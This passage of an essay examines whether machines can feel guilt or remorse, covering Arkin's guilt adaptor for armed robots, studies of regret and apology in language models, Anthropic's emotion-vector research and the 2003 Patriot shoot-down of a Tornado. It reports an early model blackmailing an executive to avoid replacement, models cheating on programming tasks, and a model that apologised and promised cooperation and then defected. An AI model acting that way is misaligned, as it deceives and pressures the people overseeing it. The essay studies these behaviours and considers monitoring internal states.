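Their text does not make clear which of these applies. The order of the steps suggests zero, because the adaptor calculates an amount only after it has found that guilt is due. The notes on the weights suggest 1.5, because under them any civilian casualty produces a small amount of guilt and any friendly casualty produces the maximum. If guilt always required the trigger, a robot that correctly predicted it would kill a soldier on its own side would acquire no guilt for doing so, which the designers surely did not want.

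Either way, each expected death adds little guilt. At 0.75 per expected death, a robot on a mission of medium importance would reach its limit only with the 134th civilian. This is not a prediction of the robot's behavior, because the governor would have to approve every one of those strikes as proportionate.

In a mixed case, the robot predicts the deaths but not the damage to the building. The damage sets off the trigger, and the formula gives 0.75 × (2 + 25) = 20.25. The building contributes 18.75 of this, and the two people contribute 1.5.

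### Disappointment under another name

The adaptor's trigger measures disappointment in the decision-theoretic sense, because it compares a strike's outcome with its forecast. It ignores strikes that turn out better than predicted. The two heaviest terms in the example also measure disappointment, and together they contribute 56.25 of the 57.75, or about 97%. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin describes the military version as concerned with "unexpectedly high levels of battle damage".

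The definitions of these terms, however, refer to harm beyond what the target's importance allows, which can differ from harm beyond the prediction. A target might be important enough to justify three deaths when the robot expects none. If two people then die, the harm exceeds the prediction but not the allowance. The researchers treat the two comparisons as closely related because the robot chooses its weapon with the target's importance in mind, and their example uses the prediction.

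The variable does not measure regret, which requires a comparison with an alternative action. Before a strike, the governor compares different weapons and release points, so the robot has some of the information it would need to calculate regret. The adaptor never uses this information after the strike. It doesn't calculate whether a missile would have spared the two civilians, or whether the helicopter should have waited.

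If the loss is the number of civilian deaths and the comparator is a missile strike, the regret of using the bomb is 2 if a missile would have killed nobody, and 0 if it would have killed the same two people. The adaptor gives a guilt value of 57.75 in both cases. If the robot had correctly expected the bomb to kill two people and used it anyway, although a missile would have killed nobody, the regret would again be 2, but the guilt would be at most 1.5. The governor's search should make this case rare, but it could still occur if the bomb had a better chance of destroying the target.

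Disappointment is a sensible quantity for a safety device to track. The governor can assess whether a strike is proportionate only if its damage predictions are roughly right. When they are badly wrong, its approval of the next strike is much less reliable, and the robot should have fewer ways to do harm until somebody finds the fault. This holds even if no alternative would have been better. An electrical fuse similarly cuts the current when something has gone wrong, without identifying the cause.

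A measure of moral failure based on disappointment is easy to manipulate. A manufacturer could keep a robot's guilt low by raising the number of deaths it predicts, for example to two per bomb. The governor would then block more strikes on unimportant targets, which would be an improvement. But the robot would still kill people in strikes on important targets, and its guilt would hardly rise because it had expected their deaths.

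### The adaptor and the conditions for remorse

Arkin and colleagues take their definition of guilt from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who says it results from breaking moral rules, particularly when this harms others. They also want the robot's guilt to arise only from effects it did not intend. But in the example, the governor had approved the strike, so the helicopter broke none of the rules in its memory. That makes it more like Williams's blameless lorry driver than the driver who neglected his brakes. If the variable resembled any human feeling, it would most likely be agent-regret.

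Remorse concerns a particular past act of one's own, and the adaptor comes closest to meeting this condition. It assesses what a single weapon release by this robot did, then adds the result to a total that determines which weapons the robot keeps. The robot would behave the same way whether a total of 57.75 came from one bad strike or from several smaller ones. The careless driver could not feel remorse about a total in which the girl's death was one of several items.

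A remorseful person also sees the act as a wrong done to someone. The adaptor registers a violation, since its heaviest finite weight applies to harm that exceeds what a rule allows, but it has no information about who the two civilians were or what the army owes their families. It converts their deaths into points on the same scale as structural damage, and one unit of excessive damage to a building adds as many points as 25 deaths that the robot expected.

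The robot's lock-out doesn't persist the way remorse does, even though the guilt total can't fall during a mission. The driver's remorse continues after he has learned all he can about brakes from the accident, whereas the lock-out lasts only until the review, when people can first draw lessons from the strike. Once the review is complete, the design gives no reason to keep the robot disarmed on account of the dead.

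The adaptor uses Smits and De Boeck's equation but does not move the robot to repair the harm. In their model, guilt involves judging that one is responsible and has violated a norm, viewing oneself negatively, worrying about the act, and tending to make restitution. Arkin and colleagues also looked at a model in which guilt makes people avoid the person they have wronged until they get a chance to put things right, and then seek that person out. A robot built on that model would have needed a way to make amends to the families of the dead. Arkin and colleagues judged most of the available models poorly suited to their purpose.

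Giving up weapons could be a sacrifice for a soldier, who might need them to survive, but not for the helicopter, which has no interest in keeping them. The soldiers who were relying on the helicopter for protection might be harmed instead.

Remorse is also painful, but the researchers explain in a footnote that the robot's "guilt" refers to the value of a variable that can change its behaviour. It does not mean that the robot has "any internal sense of guilt as a human might". People who read the phrase "guilty robot" elsewhere are unlikely to see this footnote.

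### The operator's override

An operator can lift the lock-out if he explicitly accepts responsibility and submits to an external review. Only this kind of intervention can lower the guilt total during a mission.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain the reasoning behind such overrides. They want the robot to obey the laws of war strictly, whatever the consequences. If those laws are ever set aside, a human must do it, and only to prevent an imminent catastrophe. They quote Walzer's view that a soldier or statesman who does this must accept "the burden of guilt that his action entails".

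The word "guilt" therefore has two different meanings in the same robot design. When an operator overrides the adaptor, the robot's guilt total may fall, but the operator takes on responsibility for what follows and may become guilty in Walzer's sense if the robot then kills people unlawfully. Offering to take responsibility for the careless driver's next journey would not reduce his guilt, because he would still have killed the girl.

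The design includes a procedure for making these people's responsibility explicit. Before a mission, the operator must read every instruction that requires the robot to use lethal force, along with an explanation of its justification, and tick a box to accept each one. The operator must also review how ethics experts judged similar missions in the past. People may learn to tick such boxes without thinking, but the procedure at least tells an investigator who accepted the instructions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues reply that people can accept that responsibility openly and in advance, although they admit that it would be naive to expect this to solve every problem.

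### What the researchers claim for it

Arkin and colleagues arbitrarily chose the weights and all the other numbers in the adaptor example. They describe these values as placeholders for a proof of concept and warn against using them on real missions. Simulations or reinforcement learning could later supply the values, but the team had not yet developed a way to use reinforcement learning for this.

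Nobody decided after careful thought that a damaged building should count 25 times as much as an expected civilian death, and the researchers could quickly correct that ratio. Even with better weights, someone would still have to decide how many points a death is worth, and the robot would apply that decision without being able to question it.

When Arkin and colleagues wrote their fuller account, they also had not built the adaptor's reflection stage, which would run after a mission, examine what caused the guilt, and possibly add new prohibitions to the robot's rules. They intended that the robot would never change its rules during a mission, and that the operator would get an explanation of any changes before the next one. This is a sensible precaution for a weapon, because the operator can then know which rules he is taking responsibility for.

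Without the reflection stage, the prototype can't learn from a bad strike. It gradually disables its own weapons, and human reviewers have to draw any lessons. Even with that stage, it would only have added rules, much as an army adds to its manual.

The researchers defend the adaptor on the modest grounds that a robot "willing and able to throw down one's arms" when something unexpected happens is better than one with no such mechanism. The software is designed to become less destructive, never more destructive, when outcomes are uncertain.

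"Willing" is the wrong word for a machine that has no reluctance to overcome, but the argument is good. If two otherwise identical robots caused an unexpected massacre, and one stopped shooting while the other carried on, people living under their flight path would have good reason to prefer the first. The argument has exceptions. People may die if a robot defending a convoy loses its weapons. A smaller weapon may also be worse for bystanders if the robot has to fire it several times. And an army might approve riskier strikes if it believed that the guilt variable would limit the damage.

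If the programmers had called the variable "excess damage score" instead of "guilt", the helicopter would have lost the use of its bombs and then its missiles at the same moments. The case for the adaptor would be just as strong, but fewer people would suppose that the helicopter felt remorse.

### Is the variable true or false?

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* (2015), the literature scholar Kevin LaGrandeur objects to a proposal to reduce a robot's guilt to "a simple binary variable of True or False". He thinks this is too crude to resemble human guilt, which has degrees and can be self-destructive in its extreme forms.

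In the published formula, guilt is a matter of degree. The same strike can produce 38.5, 57.75 or 77 points, and the robot loses its weapons in stages as the points add up. Arkin and colleagues note that guilt usually comes in variable amounts, which is why they needed a formula. The guilt variable does connect two parts of the adaptor that have only two states. The trigger either finds that guilt is due or doesn't, and the final lock-out is either on or off.

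LaGrandeur attributes the proposal to Arkin's 2007 technical report "Governing Lethal Behavior", which came two years before the paper on the adaptor. In the report's conclusion, which Schneier reproduced in his blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". LaGrandeur's description may fit an earlier stage of the design, but it was out of date by 2015.

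His other criticisms are stronger. He objects that the software acts only after the weapon has committed an atrocity, and the helicopter does have to kill two people before the adaptor does anything. He adds that few battlefield situations are identical, and asks how many atrocities a robot would need to commit before it learned to avoid the next one. This would be a serious problem for the reflection stage, if anyone built it. The existing prototype avoids the problem because it doesn't learn. It takes away a bomb, which prevents bombing in every situation.

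LaGrandeur concedes that acting after the event "is just the way guilt works", but this is only partly true of people, who often hold back because they expect to feel guilty later. The trust game study of psychopathic traits examined this guilt aversion. A robot that tried to keep its guilt total low, by contrast, could seldom tell in advance which strike would cause guilt, because most of its guilt comes from harm it did not predict. It would expect either no guilt or 0.75 points for each death it did predict, so it would have little reason to hold back.

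LaGrandeur's complaint would be more precise if it were that the variable measures degrees of the wrong thing. The robot's guilt grows mainly with the size of its forecasting error, whereas a person's guilt may grow with the harm, his carelessness, or how easily he could have avoided the harm. LaGrandeur also worries that a machine with real degrees of guilt might suffer, which would make it wrong to build one. The adaptor gives no grounds for that worry, because it needs only a total and some thresholds.

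### From guilt to empathy

Later versions moved the adaptor away from weapons. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, planned to use it in the care of people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so that a nurse or relative mistakes him for cold or uninterested. A small robot would help by expressing what the patient feels, through its movements, its distance from people and its speech. To decide how strongly it should respond, the adaptor would calculate

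Empathy = *a*(β − θ).

This is the guilt formula with a different name on the left. The weight *a* now reflects how much a situation calls for empathy rather than how important a mission is, and β measures what induces empathy rather than guilt. Nothing in the formula itself makes its result guilt or empathy, and engineers could also use it to decide when a lift needs maintenance. The guilt and empathy versions differ in the harms or needs that engineers feed into the formula, what the robot does with the result, and the label the engineers choose.

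In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) proposed another use for moral emotions in human-robot interaction (HRI). Their robot would consult several ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and use a model of the emotions involved to choose between them when they disagreed. One planned test was whether a robot playing a game with a child should lose on purpose. The researchers still cite the guilt adaptor and repeat that moral emotions are not simply present or absent.

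Arkin's later *Moral Emotions for Robots* lists remorse with compassion, empathy and sympathy among the emotions he hopes to add to robots, particularly those that look after children or elderly people. He therefore did not regard the guilt variable as a model of remorse. In separate work, other researchers have since given very simple software agents a "guilt" strategy, which can make them more cooperative, according to Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*.

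Arkin has since returned to autonomous weapons in a paper with neither the guilt variable nor the adaptor, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a way to grade an autonomous weapon before anyone deploys it. Evaluators would simulate many versions of a mission, such as one in which a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. They would then give the weapon a number for how well it complies with the law, and could add letters for ethical abilities beyond that.

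## Language models that apologise

Arkin's helicopter stores a number called guilt but can't write to the families of the people it killed, whereas a language model can write such a letter in seconds. Engineers build these models by training a program to predict the next piece of a text, first on a large amount of human writing and then on examples of how a helpful assistant replies. Suppose a language model approved the strike on the truck and an officer later asks it to review the decision. It may write that it should have waited, that two people are dead because it did not, and that it is deeply sorry.

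All of these phrases are common in human writing, so we can learn little from the letter alone. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) divide an apology into twelve components. Their example is a café server who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone. The server can put nine of the components into words, including the word "sorry", an admission of carelessness, an expression of remorse, a promise to put the phone away and an offer to replace the book. Another component, "demonstration", means replacing the book and putting the phone away. A language model can easily produce the nine verbal components, but we can't tell from them what it will do next or what, if anything, inside it corresponds to the remorse.

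### Regret as a score for a model's choices

Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, used external regret to measure how well large language models (LLMs) make repeated decisions. They describe external regret as how "sorry" (their quotation marks) the decision-maker is not to have made the best fixed choice.

In the main experiments, a model chose between two actions for 25 rounds. In each prompt, the researchers listed the losses of both actions in every earlier round, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked the model for the probability with which it would pick each action next. They never asked it to minimise regret, which they calculated themselves from the record.

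They estimated how fast regret grew by fitting a curve in which regret after *t* rounds is proportional to *t*^β. If β is below 1, the average regret per round falls, as "no-regret" learning requires. The table gives their estimates for GPT-4, and the last column shows what each one implies.

| How the losses behaved | β for GPT-4 | If the number of rounds doubles, regret grows |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all values in a range equally likely | 0.65 | 1.6 times |
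| Random, clustered around an average | 0.63 | 1.5 times |
| Rising or falling steadily | 0.55 | 1.5 times |
| Rising and falling in waves | 0.35 | 1.3 times |
| Alternating, with noise | 1.96 | 3.9 times |
| Set against the model's latest choice | 1.13 | 2.2 times |

In the noisy alternating sequence, the better action changed every round. Its loss shrank from 10 to 1 over the game, while the other action's loss stayed between 9 and 10. A learner that picked the action with the lower total loss so far would nearly always have been wrong. GPT-4 detected the pattern in a cleaner alternating sequence and achieved negative regret. For the last row, the researchers waited for GPT-4 to state its probabilities, then gave the action with the higher probability a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. Regret can't keep growing with an exponent near 2 for long, since a learner can lose at most 10 per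 round, but over 25 rounds GPT-4's average regret showed no sign of falling in either the noisy alternating sequence or this one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B had exponents between 0.72 and 0.99 on the first four kinds of losses, so they learned more slowly than GPT-4. All these models are now several generations old. Park and colleagues said they aimed only to introduce a more rigorous way of testing language models, not to establish whether the models are no-regret learners.

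They also proposed a way to train models to incur less regret. Ideally, training would reduce the largest regret that any sequence of losses could cause, but finding that sequence is usually too hard. Their "regret-loss" instead samples several sequences, calculates the network's regret on each, and takes an average weighted towards the largest regrets. In a simple version, a regret of *R* gets a weight of *R*^*k*. If the regrets are 10, 20 and 40, the weighted average is 30 for *k* = 1 and about 35 for *k* = 2, and it approaches 40 as *k* grows. Training then adjusts the network to lower this average, without needing labels for the right action.

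The researchers tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, not on GPT-4 itself. On the two sequences that defeated GPT-4, the small networks had exponents between 0.03 and 0.75. The researchers also proved that, for a very simple one-layer network, the best possible result of this training is equivalent to a version of follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge.

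Regret therefore shapes these networks, because the training program calculates it and adjusts their weights to reduce it. The finished network, like Hedge, just chooses actions. The paper's title is also easy to misread. A model "has regret" in this sense when it has chosen badly, so an ideal model would have none, whereas we would think worse of the officer who approved the strike if she had no remorse.

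### A model that says it regrets its answer

A chatbot that writes "I regret my earlier answer" is using the word in something closer to its everyday sense. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, count a model as showing regret when it explicitly acknowledges regret for a false answer after seeing new information. They worked with 1,356 factual questions and three sizes of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. For each question, they took three steps:

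1. They gave the model false evidence and asked the question.
2. They gave it a hint that cast doubt on the evidence without revealing the truth, and asked, "Do you regret your previous answer?"
3. They gave it true evidence, and asked which previous answer it regretted and what its final answer was.

The wording of these prompts almost determines the reply. The last one is phrased as if the model regrets one of its answers and need only say which. A program that continues text plausibly will tend to name one, just as it would name a favourite colour if asked.

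Cui and colleagues then examined the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces at each word. They collected the hidden states at the word "regret" in the second and third answers, and at equivalent positions in the first answers, where the model expressed no regret. They trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. With hidden states from the last layer, it was right between 97.3% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the size of the model, even after they had disabled some of the neurons at random.

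The classifier may simply have learned to recognise the word "regret". Searching for that word would also pick up answers such as "I do not regret what I said", unless the researchers removed them. They reply that the hidden state at this word draws on everything the model has read so far, including its error and the correction. This is true, but it does not show which part of that information the classifier used. A useful comparison would have been to test the classifier on the same word in a different setting, such as a story about a woman who regrets selling her house.

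Cui and colleagues also sorted the neurons into "regret", "non-regret" and "dual" groups by when they were active. Disabling the regret neurons alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by a few points at most. In the largest model, disabling the regret and dual neurons together cut accuracy to 49.3%, while disabling the same number of random neurons left it at 99.7%. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the two groups jointly cause expressions of regret. But these groups made up 7,889 of the 8,192 neurons in that layer, and without them the classifier labelled every sample "no regret". The test measured what the classifier could detect, not whether the model would stop writing that it was sorry.

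A better experiment might still find a mechanism by which models acknowledge errors, which would be useful because people need to know when an earlier answer was false. But the mechanism would have little to do with remorse, since the researchers had misled the models into giving false answers and those answers wronged nobody.

### What models do after they apologise

We doubt an apology from someone who soon repeats the offence. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) compares apologies with later conduct in four language models: Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the other player gets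 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

Two copies of the same model played each game:

1. A prompt told each copy how the last round had ended, for example that it had defected while its opponent cooperated.
2. Each copy decided whether to apologise. If it did, it wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, repairing trust, future benefit and politeness.
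3. A new prompt showed each copy both decisions, messages and reasons, and asked whether it would now cooperate or defect.

The study produced 8,640 records of such games. In 480 of them, the prompt described only the last round. In another 7,680, it also described the round before that and who had apologised in it. The remaining 480 games let the models offer compensation.

The researchers made up the outcomes, so the models never played the rounds they apologised for. This let the researchers give every model identical situations, but the apologies could not meet the first condition for remorse, which requires a past act of one's own. A person who read a stranger's claim that he had cheated a business partner would want to check it before apologising.

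GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they were told that they had defected, and rarely when they were told that they had cooperated. In 30 games between two copies of Mistral, however, one copy was told that it had cooperated and that its opponent had taken advantage of it, and it apologised every time. The opponent apologised too, and then both defected in every game. When the prompt also described an earlier round, both copies cooperated in 103 of 480 games. In nearly all of those 103, the earlier round had supposedly ended in mutual cooperation.

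The other models' behaviour matched their apologies better. After defecting against a cooperating opponent and apologising for it, GPT-5.5 cooperated about 96% of the time. Its opponent cooperated only 66% of the time, so apologising and then cooperating often failed to restore cooperation. Claude cooperated in 73% of such games when it had apologised and 41% when it had not. But when its opponent had exploited it, Claude cooperated less often if it had apologised (48%) than if it had not (68%).

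GPT-5.5's record is consistent with sincere apologies. However, it apologised so consistently after defecting that there are no games without apologies to compare, and it might have cooperated just as often without apologising. Claude's 73% and 41% do not show that apologising made a difference either, because whatever led it to apologise in some games may also have led it to cooperate. Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that their results are associations and describe "observable signalling and behaviour, not sincere remorse or restored trust".

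The reasons the models picked were also poor predictors of cooperation. When a model had supposedly defected against a cooperator and gave repairing trust as its reason, both players went on to cooperate in about 74% of Claude's games but only 23% of Mistral's.

### Apologies that come with compensation

A model can apologise without giving anything up, so the researchers also let an apologising model take over some of its opponent's penalty. The table covers games in which the model had supposedly defected against a cooperating opponent. Its second and third columns come from games without compensation, and the other two from games that allowed it.

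| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Opponent cooperated | Offered compensation | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Mistral offered compensation every time, and on average it took over 3.5 penalty points. It then defected in 12 of the 30 games. Claude and its opponent both cooperated in 3 of the 14 games where Claude had compensated its opponent, and in 9 of the 16 where it had apologised without compensation. Willingness to compensate was therefore a poor predictor of what these two models did next.

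The fourth condition for remorse concerns the urge to repair a wrong even when doing so requires a sacrifice. The models' offers of compensation are weak evidence of this urge because the models lost nothing by offering points. Each game ended with the next choice, and the adjusted penalties did not count towards any later score.

When Mistral had been exploited in these games, it again apologised all 30 times, offered no points, and then defected every time. Its opponent cooperated in 21 of these games, so Mistral usually ended up exploiting the other player. A typical message read, "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." The regret makes sense as a gambler's regret, since cooperating had brought a penalty of 10 and defecting would have brought one of 6 or 8, depending on the version. But a player who regretted that difference would defect next time, whereas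 the message promises to work towards cooperation.

It isn't clear that Mistral was deceiving anybody, though a person who behaved like this would seem two-faced. Some messages in the study described defection as cooperation, which suggests that a model had confused the two options. Ufeoshi and colleagues also mention inconsistent choices and strategic communication as possible explanations. The apology and the next action came from separate prompts, connected only by the text of the second prompt.

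### How researchers found a vector for guilt

A model's choices in a game do not reveal what produced them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, therefore studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They started with a list of 171 words for emotions, including "guilty", and looked for a pattern of activity corresponding to each one:

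1. They asked the model to write short stories in which a character feels the emotion. They used 100 topics and requested 12 stories on each, which makes 1,200 stories about guilt.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. They ignored the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story, because the emotion might not be apparent yet.
3. They averaged the activity over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This leaves what is distinctive about the guilt stories.
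4. They removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral texts.

The result is an "emotion vector", a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's internal activity. Researchers can use it to measure how strongly the emotion concept is active while the model reads or writes. They can also "steer" the model by adding the vector to its activity, then observe what changes.

The vector for "guilty" makes the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". It also responds to situations that do not name the emotion. In one test, a user wrote that she had forgotten her mother's birthday, and that her mother had found out she was at a party instead of calling. The "guilty" vector became active just before Claude's reply, even though the mistake was the user's. The vector represents the concept of guilt wherever it is relevant to the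 text, whether the guilt belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant.

Steering experiments showed that such vectors affect what the model does. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time, from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

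Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes two more serious tests. In one, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The version that Anthropic released rarely uses blackmail. In the other test, the model faced programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, and the "desperate" vector made it more likely to cheat, while the "calm" vector made it less likely.

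With the "desperate" vector added, the model cheated more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The summary includes no similar experiment with the "guilty" vector, so we don't know whether steering with it would make a model more likely to admit what it had done.

### Whether a passing state could be remorse

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that the model expresses itself and behaves like a person influenced by an emotion, and that an internal representation of the emotion helps cause this. They say explicitly that these do not imply any subjective experience. They therefore leave open whether the model feels any pain, which the fifth condition for remorse requires.

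Claude's emotion vectors are mostly "local", meaning they reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude tells a story about a grieving widow, the vectors may represent the widow's emotions until the story ends, and then represent Claude's again. The researchers found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state that persists in ongoing neural activity.

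In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector rose as the model decided to blackmail the executive and returned to normal when it went back to routine emails. This seems to count against the model meeting the third condition, that remorse does not lapse once the person has learned the lesson. A human assistant who felt remorse about the blackmail would still feel it while writing the next email. But desperation ought to fade when the crisis is over, so the activity of the "guilty" vector at that point would be more informative.

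Locality doesn't settle the matter, however. The careless driver doesn't think about the girl every minute either. His remorse lasts because it comes back, for years, whenever something reminds him of her. Something similar can happen in a language model within one conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model can keep track of emotional states by using earlier parts of the text. While the record of a strike remained in the text, the activity associated with guilt could return each time the strike became relevant.

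A much bigger problem is that, by default, a new conversation starts without the text of the old one, so an operator could end the model's apparent remorse by opening a new window. He could prevent this by adding a note about the strike to every later conversation, but then he would decide how long the remorse lasted. The model might also respond in the same way to a note about a strike that never happened, as the models in the prisoner's dilemma did to invented defections. People can also misremember what they did, but the driver normally remembers the accident because he was there.

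Engineers could instead retrain the model on the incident. It might then learn to wait longer before approving a strike without retaining any record of the two passersby, which is nearly the opposite of what the third condition requires. Training also affects how strongly a model represents emotions. According to Anthropic, the later stages of Sonnet 4.5's training made the vectors for "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and the vector for "enthusiastic" less active. If a company can raise or lower a model's guilt, the level of guilt is evidence about the company's preferences as well as about the model.

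It is also unclear whose remorse this would be. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor and Claude, the helpful assistant, to the character it plays. Dostoevsky had to understand guilt very well to write *Crime and Punishment*, but he did not have to feel guilty of murder. The comparison is limited because Raskolnikov could not hurt anyone outside the novel. When a language model with access to email plays an assistant who sends a threat, a real person may receive it.

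### What psychologists would want to see

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that Anthropic has found representations of emotion concepts, not emotions. The two psychologists ask whether a system does two things that emotions do in people and animals, and they do not require it to have a body, a face or even conscious feeling.

One is to interpret a situation according to what matters to the individual, so that the same event can frighten one person and excite another. They accept that Claude does something like this when it responds to the emotional significance of a conversation. But they think Anthropic's vectors are suspiciously consistent. Brain imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, and a person's fear varies from one occasion to the next. A single, stable "afraid" vector looks to them more like knowledge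 of what the word means.

Emotions also reorganise how a person thinks and acts for a while. When someone is frightened, her attention narrows, she decides faster, and her body gets ready to run. These changes last until the danger has passed. Guilt motivates people to repair what they have done. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing comparable in Claude, whose network has the same structure at every step. In their view, the emotion vectors affect its output like any other context.

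Part of this argument is open to question. A network with a fixed structure can still weight parts of a text differently depending on what it has read, as transformers do. Anthropic's experiments mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, so they do not show whether desperation also narrows what it attends to. Even if steering did not produce an emotion, it changed the model's conduct considerably. Goldenberg and Gross themselves report that the blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72% when the researchers steered towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to 0% when they steered the other way.

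Their objection is stronger about duration, because they expect an emotion to last through an episode and affect several kinds of processing at once. They say they would accept that a language model had emotions if researchers found this. They already accept that groups of people can have emotions, since a frightened group's attention narrows and its decisions speed up together, even though no single body contains the fear. For guilt, researchers could test whether a model that had caused harm kept trying to repair it through a series of unrelated tasks, when nobody had mentioned the harm again.

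### The case for taking functional emotions seriously

Anthropic argues that refusing to use psychological language about models has its own risks. Calling a model "desperate" can encourage people to trust it too much or become attached to it, but in these experiments the word also names a measurable pattern of activity that makes blackmail and cheating more likely. An engineer who refused on principle to look for such a pattern might miss a warning. Developers could monitor the vectors while a model is working and examine its output more closely when activation of the "desperate" vector rises sharply.

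This argument doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything. A functional emotion could be dangerous or useful in a machine with no inner life, just as Arkin's guilt variable could disarm a helicopter. Functional emotions also have a better claim to their names than the guilt variable has. Arkin's team used the word "guilt" for a total that mostly measures forecasting errors. The "guilty" vector comes from stories about guilty people and responds to a forgotten birthday as well as to the word "guilty", so it carries information about what guilt is that the helicopter lacked.

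Understanding guilt doesn't make someone remorseful, since a good con artist understands remorse well enough to fake it. The case that a model meets the conditions for remorse would be stronger with evidence that a representation of guilt became active because of something the model had actually done to somebody, and that this led it to confess and make amends when staying silent would have served its goals better. Steering experiments are a promising way to test whether the representation leads to confession and amends, and they would be more informative than asking the model how it feels.

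Anthropic also warns against training models to hide emotional expression, because a model might learn to mask the underlying representations without losing them. Training could just as plausibly add emotional expression without changing the representations. If an army rewarded a model for remorseful reports about its strikes, the reports would become more remorseful, whether or not anything else in the model changed.

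## The 2003 Patriot shoot-down under five kinds of review

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its pilot and navigator. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. British and American investigators spent months working out why this happened, so we can compare their findings with what four kinds of automatic review would have produced for the same incident.

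### The minute before the launch

A Patriot battery uses a radar, a control station and launchers to shoot down aircraft or missiles. The battery in this case was protecting ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its rules of engagement also allowed it to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence of events. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent when a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed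 their rules and launched a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two men as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams. Their families asked the ministry not to release further details.

US Central Command, which ran the war, reported that the battery's operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, according to FlightGlobal. The battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, so the operators had good reason to take the next alarm seriously.

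### What the British inquiry found and changed

The Royal Air Force (RAF) held a Board of Inquiry, which had the wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses. It found that the Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base happened to meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

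An IFF reply would have prevented the mistake. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some faults of this kind might not trigger a cockpit warning.

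Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes it needed to check for it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio link with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that this isolation might have made it harder to get the codes. It also left the crew without a wider picture of the aircraft around them. (When the Board called the battery "autonomous", it meant that the soldiers were working apart from their headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets.)

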